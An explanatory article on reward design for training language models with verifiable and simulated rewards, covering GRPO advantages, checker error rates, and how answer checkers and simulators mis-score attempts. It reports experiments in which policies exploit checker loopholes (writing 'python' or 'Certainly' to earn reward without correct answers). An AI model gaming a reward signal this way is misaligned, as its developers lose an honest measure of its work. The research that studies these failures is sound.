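# Reward design for reinforcement learning with verifiable and simulated outcomes

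## How a checked outcome becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm changes the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the earlier work involved games and simulated robots. Since about 2024, the method has also become a standard way to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to do mathematics and write software.

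Reward design determines where the score comes from. Training can produce too many attempts for people to grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run at the company DeepSeek with 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts. Designers therefore use programs to grade the attempts. A program can compare a final answer with a key, run submitted code against tests, or simulate a physical system and measure what happens.

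### Attempts, rewards and updates

The model being trained is called the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a rule that turns a task into an attempt. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random, so eight runs on the same question produce eight different attempts. The *outcome* is the end result that the score depends on, such as a final number, a program's behaviour or the path of a simulated robot, and the *reward* is the score itself. The *update* then changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the next round starts from the slightly altered policy.

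The policy learns from its own attempts and their scores, without the worked solutions that a model copies in supervised training, so it needs to succeed sometimes on its own. Lambert says in *Lecture 5*, part of a course on training language models, that this approach became workable in about 2024, once the underlying models were good enough.

### The group-relative advantage

A raw reward makes a poor guide. If the policy already solves a question nineteen times in twenty, one more success carries almost no information, while a single success on a question it nearly always fails is worth a lot. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected, and the difference is the *advantage*. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath*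 (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): draw a group of attempts at the same task and use their average reward as the baseline. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/G) Σ rⱼ and σ = √[(1/G) Σ (rⱼ − μ)²].

Here μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ.

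Take eight attempts at one maths question, of which two are right and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two right attempts lie 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and σ is the square root of that, about 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54, a difference that matters little.)

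GRPO then assigns an attempt's advantage to every token in it. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts, in proportion to 1.73, and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong attempts, in proportion to 0.58. To keep the change small, GRPO stops rewarding further movement in the same direction once an attempt's probability has changed by more than a set proportion since the policy produced it. It also adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy. Because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, a mistaken step in an attempt that reaches the right answer also gets +1.73.

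Dividing by σ is contested. With one right attempt in eight instead of two, the lone success would get +2.65, so the division gives rare successes extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias because it weights questions differently according to their difficulty. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out, which changes the advantages in the worked example to +0.75 and −0.25. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update always points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones, and its size is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. A question with one success in eight therefore produces an update about 66% as large as an evenly split question does under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. In their controlled run on 6,000 artificial prompts,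 GRPO improved results on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each prompt was little more than a single adjustable success probability, so the run illustrates the algebra but is weaker evidence of how a language model will behave. Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on how much the designer wants the hard questions solved.

In both variants, the policy learns nothing from a question if every attempt in the group earns the same reward, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (σ is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

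Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for a question it solves half the time but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Using recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44% for groups of eight. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports 60.7% in a real run. The usual remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. According to Lambert's lecture, many teams also test their questions beforehand and keep those the policy solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time. Both remedies require generating and scoring attempts that are then discarded.

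### The oracle, and the two rewards

GRPO receives a list of rewards and no other information about which attempts were right. The rewards come from the *oracle*, the program or procedure that judges each outcome. An oracle in this sense can make mistakes, although Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reserve the word for a perfect judge and warn that "a verifier is not an oracle". Because the oracle can be wrong, the *intended reward*, which the designer would give with full knowledge of the attempt, may differ from the *emitted reward*, which the oracle issues. Only the emitted reward reaches the training algorithm.

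Gupta and Joshi's simplest example is a checker that compares strings of characters, so it treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Suppose a third attempt in the group of eight was also right, but gave 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. With the intended rewards, three of the eight attempts succeed and each gets an advantage of +1.29. With the emitted rewards, the third attempt gets −0.58, and the update makes the policy a little less likely to write a correct answer in that form. If the oracle instead accepted a wrong attempt, that attempt would get the same +1.73 as a real success.

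The intended reward is a design choice. Gupta and Joshi point out that designers usually intend to reward a correct final answer. If they want to reward valid reasoning instead, a correct answer reached through two cancelling mistakes should get a reward of 0, and an oracle that checks only the answer will wrongly reward it.

### Three kinds of oracle

The simplest oracle compares an answer with a key. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The instructions require the policy to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting notation that a program can find easily. The oracle ignores the working above the box, extracts the box's contents, compares them with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

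For software, the oracle runs the attempt. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each number is the sum of the two before it). The oracle runs the submitted function and tests that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A common rule gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, though some designers give a reward in proportion to the number passed. No answer key could list every acceptable program, since there are endlessly many ways to write the function. The tests don't require a key because they check only what the function returns for the three inputs the test writer chose.

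In the third case the oracle runs a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move under forces. MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a standard engine for control research, and *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rewards for three of its usual tasks. In one of them, HalfCheetah, the policy chooses the torque at each joint of a simulated running body. The engine computes the next position, and the reward for that moment is a weight times forward progress minus another weight times effort. If the weights are 1 and 0.1, the reward for a moment with progress 2 and effort 3 is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The score for the attempt is the sum of these rewards over the whole run. Hopper adds a term for healthy posture, and Humanoid also subtracts a penalty for contact forces. An engineering design can be scored the same way. For example, the engine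 can apply a load to a proposed bracket and compute the deflection, which determines the reward.

### "Verifiable" and "simulated"

The first two oracles issue *verifiable rewards*, and the third works on a *simulated outcome*. These labels describe different properties, so an oracle doesn't have to fit exactly one of them. A reward is verifiable when the verdict comes from an automatic check against a reference answer, a test suite or a formal specification. A simulated outcome comes from a computed model of the world instead of an observation.

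The sum of primes can be verified without a simulation. HalfCheetah computes the reward directly from the physics engine's numbers, with no reference to compare them to, because nobody has an answer key for how the simulated cheetah should run.

A reward can be both verifiable and simulated. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), a language model answers mechanics questions whose answer key is a value recorded from a simulator, and it earns a positive reward when its answer is within 5% of that value. The check is mechanical, but it establishes only agreement with the simulator. If the simulator models friction incorrectly, a policy that reproduces the error still earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) also combines the two. Its policy writes programs that numerically solve the equations of physical systems,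 and the reward depends on both whether the program gives a valid result and how far that result is from a hidden reference solution.

A reward can be computed automatically without being verifiable. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards based on compiling and running code from scores based on the submitted text's similarity to a reference. A program can resemble the reference closely and still fail, or look nothing like it and work.

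Both labels also exclude the kind of reward that dominated chatbot training before 2024. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its output serves as the reward. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, which has no definitive answer and requires the grader to judge clarity and helpfulness. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, distinguishes RLHF from training with verifiable rewards by its use of a learned judge instead of a program.

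DeepSeek used both rule-based rewards and learned reward models. For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* describes using only fixed rules, because the team had found that neural reward models are prone to *reward hacking* in large runs, in which the policy raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For general requests, the team used reward models. The one for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 preference pairs labelled through repeated judgments by an earlier DeepSeek model, so even "human feedback" can be a loose description. The team added these rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had seen that longer exposure could lead to hacking. The training algorithm, GRPO, works with either kind of reward, and was first used with a learned reward model in *DeepSeekMath*.

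### Where the method came from

Lambert remarks that training on whether the answer is correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Several groups tried it on language models in 2022 and 2023. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) later named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for training language models. They had first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but changed the term because a test suite can check a program without containing the one true solution. Their method replaces the reward model in RLHF with a checking function, which gives a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and trains the model with PPO. They used about 30,000 prompts covering school maths, competition maths, and instructions with checkable constraints. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results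 noisier, and the check alone did better on school maths.

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school maths test, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. OpenAI had already released o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had trained the model. R1-Zero, the version trained only with rule-based rewards, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition during training. According to Lambert, this kind of training mostly applied old ideas at a new scale, and the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

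By 2026, most open reasoning models rely on RLVR, according to Gupta and Joshi. Reinforcement learning also still improves very large models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 6 points on many coding benchmarks over a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. Developers now mix rewards from checks with rubrics and other signals so commonly that Lambert's lecture treats the clean split between RLHF and RLVR as a teaching device rarely seen in practice.

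## What makes an outcome check faithful

An oracle is faithful to the extent that the reward it emits matches the intended reward on the attempts the policy actually makes. When the reward is 0 or 1, a *false positive* is a wrong attempt that earns a 1, and a *false negative* is a right attempt that earns a 0. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that are false positives, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of right attempts that are false negatives.

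### From two error rates to one number

Write r* for the intended reward and r for the emitted one. A wrong attempt (r* = 0) earns a 1 with probability FPR, so its average emitted reward is FPR. A right attempt (r* = 1) earns a 1 with probability 1 − FNR. The difference between these averages is 1 − FPR − FNR, and this difference is J. Both cases therefore fit on one line:

E[r | r*] = FPR + J × r*, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

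E is the average over many attempts. J is the statistic known as Youden's index, and it equals 1 for a perfect oracle. At J = 0, right and wrong attempts earn the reward equally often, and below 0 the wrong ones earn it more often.

The constant disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the average emitted reward in a large group is FPR + J × p. Subtracting this from the line above leaves J × (r* − p), whereas a perfect oracle would leave r* − p. The errors therefore multiply the average advantage by J. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, J is 0.85, so the average advantage shrinks by 15%.

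That result is exact for Dr. GRPO, which stops after the subtraction. GRPO also divides by the spread of the emitted rewards, and errors change that spread. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that the factor for GRPO is J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the spread of the intended rewards and σ̃ the spread of the emitted ones. For a question the policy solves one time in four, the two spreads are nearly equal (0.433 and 0.440) and the factor is 0.84. For a question it solves one time in fifty, the spreads are 0.14 and 0.25 and the factor is 0.48, so the same oracle removes more than half the signal.

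### Why hard tasks suffer most

The share of rewarded attempts that are right depends on how often the policy solves the questions, so J alone doesn't determine it. Suppose the same oracle grades 1,000 attempts at questions the policy solves 20% of the time. It rewards 180 of the 200 right attempts and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 18% of the rewarded attempts (40 of 220) are wrong. If the policy solves the questions only 2% of the time, the oracle rewards 18 of the 20 right attempts and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so 73% of the rewarded attempts (49 of 67) are wrong.

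Removing every false negative would barely help on the harder questions, since 49 of 69 rewarded attempts (71%) would still be wrong. To bring that share back down to 18%, the designer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

Group-relative training adds a further problem on the harder questions, where 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt. A perfect oracle would fail every attempt in these groups, so they would have no effect on training. With an FPR of 5%, a third of them contain at least one false positive, and a lone false positive gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO. DAPO's filter keeps these groups because their rewards are mixed, so about two-thirds of the groups it keeps contain no correct attempt. Methods that favour rare successes more strongly are more exposed. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*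 that maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, whose weights grow as successes become scarcer, gives a single false positive on a hard task the largest possible weight.

A policy can still learn when 73% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, because a right attempt earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one only 5% of the time. A particular wrong answer that earns the reward by luck will go unrewarded most other times it appears, so its probability falls over many groups. This argument does not hold if the same wrong answer earns the reward every time.

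### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if it depends only on whether the attempt is right, and *systematic* if it depends on the question or on some other property of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word. The derivation of J requires errors to be random.

The policy can cause only some systematic errors. If a certain word makes the oracle accept any answer, the policy can learn to write that word. But it can't spread a wrong number in the answer key from one question to others. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the oracle. Egashira and colleagues built an oracle that accepted any attempt containing "python".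 One of their models never wrote the word during training, and it learned as if the oracle were perfect.

### Experiments with random errors

Researchers study the effect of random errors by corrupting an accurate oracle's verdicts at a chosen rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) did this with unit tests, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python tasks. Whether to flip a verdict was decided independently for each attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks on its first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1 it solved 0.16%.

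In the paper's mathematical model of GRPO, the sign of J determines whether the probability of a wrong attempt shrinks or grows. With any positive J, the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards, but a lower J makes this take longer. The experiment supports the prediction about the sign, but it doesn't show whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended.

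The prediction also fails when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the policy, as standard GRPO does. Training then settles at a lower accuracy, where the penalty balances the weakened reward signal, as Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both show. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, random flips with J = 0.3 reduced the final accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 52.2% to 24.9%. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points under the same flips, so J alone is a poor predictor of the damage to a particular model.

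At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives when Rad and colleagues compared them. With J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% with only false negatives (FNR 70%) and 14.6% with only false positives (FPR 70%). The likely reason is the division by σ̃, the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ̃. For a task the model solves 12.8% of the time, false negatives leave few rewards, so σ̃ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. With false positives, σ̃ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. In groups of eight, false negatives produce many more unanimous groups, and the gaps fall to about 0.75 and 0.60, but the gap is still larger with false negatives.

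Above a solve rate of one half, the order reverses. Rad and colleagues cite a different part of their theory, the speed of learning late in training. But that speed is higher without false negatives, which would favour the run with false positives. Their result is therefore a reason to fear false positives especially on hard tasks.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that a model can still learn when many of its rewards are wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and reversed the rewards for all four attempts at randomly chosen questions. The model started at 5% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2). Training failed when 50% were reversed (J = 0).

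Other results in the same paper make it hard to generalise from this. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Qwen peaked at 70.21% under a reward given for phrases such as "first, I need to", regardless of the answer. Much of its improvement seems to have come from abilities it already had, which even an inaccurate reward can bring out. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, against 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain largely vanished on a newer competition.

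Reversing whole questions also does less harm than it might seem, at least for group-relative methods. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, reversing the group gives eight 1s, which are still identical and so still have no effect. Flipping individual attempts adds false successes to such a group, so its rewards are no longer identical. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. With whole-group noise of up to 20%, the model stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result, and at 30% it stayed within about 2 points. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual attempts in these experiments lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had chosen whole-question flips because they expected individual ones to do little harm.

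### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues worked with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect oracle is easy to write. They added one error at a time to that oracle and trained two open models with each version. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model solved after training.

| Error added to the perfect oracle | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
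| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two rows for random errors have the same J, but which is worse depends on the model. OLMo lost more to false negatives, as expected for a model that spends much of its training above a 50% solve rate, while Qwen lost slightly more to false positives.

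Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the oracle rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and resumed improving after a delay. A model can't avoid false negatives if the oracle rejects every answer in a whole subject, since no answer in that subject earns a reward.

With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once every attempt contained the word, all attempts in a group received the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number as its output. Training reinforced this habit, and the models lost the ability to add.

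To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a perfect oracle, so it is negative if those attempts are worse than the rest. They then tried dozens of three-word triggers on OLMo:

- "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of attempts before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model ended up repeating the prompt, and its true accuracy fell to 2%.
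- "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of attempts and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The model never exploited it and reached 89%.
- "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of attempts and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. Accuracy levelled off at 68%.

Attempts with "let me verify" were about as bad as those with "reason step by", but there were fewer of them. The phrase disappeared before the loophole could make it common.

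An audit before training would not have shown that an oracle that accepts "reason step by" is more harmful than one with random false positives. Its false positive rate starts at roughly 13% and it has no false negatives, so J is about 0.87. Random false positives with J = 0.5 lowered the same model's score by 6 points, while this error erased nearly all of it. The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models didn't adopt it, and training was close to normal.

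Using the perfect oracle on every tenth step restored most of the lost accuracy in the runs that had levelled off. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

Errors that the policy can't trigger lie between these cases. In experiments by Zhu and Kang, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

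### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows the checker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) can remove the bias from the average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.118 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.059. A correct attempt then averages 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0, as intended. The correction doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate, and dividing by a small J magnifies their noise.

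In GRPO this replacement has no effect on its own, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also divide by an estimate of the intended rewards' spread instead of the emitted rewards' spread. In Dr. GRPO, the subtraction of FPR cancels and only the division by J remains, which just makes the steps larger if the error rates are the same for every question. Egashira and colleagues observe the same of a related correction in Cai, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Larger steps can still help when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

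The reported gains from correcting for reward model errors vary considerably. To estimate the error rates of learned reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of a school maths dataset, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers and counted the reward models' wrong verdicts. One reward model had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, and correcting for these raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. On code, where the false positive rate was 53%, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

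Some of these differences may be due to chance. In one GRPO comparison, correcting the rewards without replacing the spread lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. Since the two updates are algebraically the same, the drop probably comes from variation between runs, and it is larger than several of the reported gains.

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward* correction that needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a way to estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected attempts to a small second checker. When false negatives tied to format were introduced artificially, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checkers, corrections of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

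Both methods assume one error rate for all right attempts and another for all wrong ones. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when given the true rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive. The formula (r − FPR)/J seems unlikely to help there, because its only input from an attempt is the emitted reward. An attempt that earns a 1 through a trigger word gets 1.118, the same as a real success. As the policy learns the trigger, the false positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches 0. An estimate from before training is therefore soon useless, and using an up-to-date one would mean dividing by almost zero.

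### Oracles that return a number

When the oracle is a simulator, the simplest measure of fidelity is the size of the error, meaning the difference between the simulated value and the one a measurement would give. But how the error varies between attempts at the same task is what matters for training. Suppose three designs deserve scores of 10, 12 and 14. If the simulator adds 3 to each, the group baseline removes the 3, just as it removes the constant FPR. If the simulator inflates every score by a tenth, GRPO removes the inflation when it divides by the spread. But if the simulator adds 5 to the first design's score alone, the worst design gets the highest reward.

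Even a uniform error matters when the check uses a threshold. Suppose a bracket passes if it bends by less than 2 mm under load, and the simulator underestimates all bending by 5%. The simulator still ranks the brackets correctly, but it wrongly passes every bracket that bends by between 2 and 2.1 mm.

Irregular errors produce mistakes on both sides of the 2 mm limit. Suppose the simulator's errors across designs follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. Then 31% of brackets that really bend by 2.05 mm pass, but only 2% of those that bend by 2.2 mm do, and 31% of brackets that bend by 1.95 mm fail. The false positive rate therefore depends on how close the policy's designs are to the limit, and a policy that is also rewarded for saving material will move towards it. The designer can require a simulated value below 1.8 mm, which lowers the pass rate at 2.05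 mm from 31% to under 1%, but then 93% of the good brackets at 1.95 mm fail too.

These errors are irregular across designs, but they aren't random in the sense the theory of J requires. A deterministic simulator makes the same error every time it receives the same design, so once the policy finds a bracket that wrongly passes, that bracket will keep passing.

A similar problem arises when the simulator supplies the answer key, as in the physics questions, where the oracle accepts any answer within 5% of a simulated value. If that value is 4% too high, the oracle accepts answers from 1.2% below the truth to 9.2% above it, rather than 5% either way. If the value is 6% too high, the oracle rejects the exact answer.

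Whether a loose tolerance is an error depends on the intended reward, since an engineer may be content with an answer within 5%. When the designer wants the exact answer, the arithmetic experiments suggest that a loose tolerance impairs learning. With a 10% tolerance, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This oracle produced fewer false positives at the start, but the results were worse, probably because it pushed the models towards consistent over- or underestimates. A simulator that is always off in the same direction could have the same effect.

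A numerical oracle also has a *range of validity*, the conditions under which its error stays small. A standard calculation of how a steel bracket bends assumes that twice the load gives twice the bending. This is accurate for small loads. Past a certain stress the steel deforms permanently, but the calculation still returns a plausible number. A designer who checks the simulator on ordinary brackets will find it accurate, but training can lead the policy to design brackets so thin that the calculation no longer applies.

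Binary checkers can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that judged answers without a key and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training. The equivalent for a simulator is to compare its values for the trained policy's designs with measurements or a more accurate simulation.

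## Exact answer checks

When a question has a known answer, the oracle checks the policy's final answer against a key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides this check into three steps: extracting the final answer from the attempt, normalising it by removing differences in notation that don't affect its meaning, and comparing the result with the key. An error at any step can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

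### From an attempt to a verdict

Suppose the answer key is 1/2, and after two pages of working an attempt ends with "so the probability is 0.5." The program first has to find the 0.5. Training prompts usually ask the policy to put its answer in a box so that the program doesn't have to choose among all the numbers in the text. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal choice as the candidate that best fits the question. Rule-based programs approximate this by searching for fixed text patterns, which works poorly on long reasoning with many intermediate results and abandoned answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction rule alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

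Normalisation then removes the full stop after 0.5, along with stray spaces and typesetting commands that only change how an answer looks. Chen and colleagues describe a more thorough version that also repairs small syntax errors, simplifies the algebra and makes units consistent.

The result depends on how the checker compares the answers. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal as numbers, but a string comparison gives the attempt a 0 because the characters differ. Symbolic algebra also accepts them, since the program converts both answers to expressions, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. The symbolic method is slower, but it also works for answers with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. Some checkers try string, numerical and symbolic comparison in order and accept the answer at the first match.

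Numerical comparison can also accept wrong answers. Xin tested a checker that allows a relative difference of 0.0001 between the answer and the key. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 but accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then within the tolerance. A policy that miscounts by one on a question with an answer that large would therefore still earn the reward.

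Sets and intervals are harder to check than single numbers. Suppose the key is 2 < x < 5 and the policy answers (2, 5). Extraction and normalisation work, but the strings differ and there is no single number to compare. Symbolic comparison succeeds only if the program converts both answers into the same set, and it could just as well parse (2, 5) as a point in the plane. Order doesn't matter in a set, so {1, 3} and {3, 1} are equal but differ as strings. Xin rewrote answers in set notation without changing their meaning, and the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, rejected 37.5% of the rewrites. The checker that accepts 10,001 could not parse any of them, so it gave no verdict.

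Some answers match only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the key is π/4 and the model answers 45°. Both are right because the question asks for an angle, but the checker receives only the two answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a checker rejects an infinite product because the key uses n as the index, the model uses m, and the key also contains the words "The generating function is".

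### How often rule-based checkers fail

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, after confirming that these closely matched human judgments. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99. *Recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, averaged 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the checker. On general science questions, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

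A checker's precision depends on how often the model is right, so a precision of 0.99 on one set of questions may not hold on harder ones. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. A checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.93 accepts 744 right answers and about 8 wrong ones. Those 8 are nearly 4% of the 200 wrong answers, and at that false positive rate, accepted wrong answers can outnumber accepted right ones on hard questions. More reassuringly, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 but accepted no wrong ones.

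Recall also falls as models improve. It averaged 0.92 for the two strongest models that Huang and colleagues tested and was higher for the weaker ones. They say this is because only strong models solve the questions with complicated answers, which the rules handle worst.

Xin's audit shows that the choice of checker strongly affects how many correct answers are accepted. Xin rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection is a mistake. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were configurations of Math-Verify, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9% and disagreed with each other on about half of the rewrites. For the default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections. For example, it accepted one half but rejected one half followed by a full stop.

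These percentages aren't error rates for training, because a policy doesn't produce every rewrite equally often. The ranking can also mislead, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The highest scorer, which cleans up and compares strings, rejected every rewritten set, but this didn't lower its score because it isn't meant to handle sets.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, generated four attempts at each problem in Big-Math and collected about 226,000 that contained a boxed answer but failed the check. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were right, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one error. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were words in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The false negative rate, which is the share of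 right answers that were rejected, was much lower than 38.5%, probably closer to 10%, because the checker accepted most of the attempts.

False negatives also remove whole questions from training. In a run by Xu and colleagues on hard questions, the checker found no right answer among the eight attempts for about 50% of questions early in training, while the language models found none for only 35%. So about 15% of questions had right answers but produced no update, because every attempt got a 0. Mistaken rejections tend to occur together. For example, if all eight attempts give 45° and the key has π/4, a checker that misses the equivalence rejects them all. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within a group, though question difficulty may explain part of it.

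### Wrong answer keys

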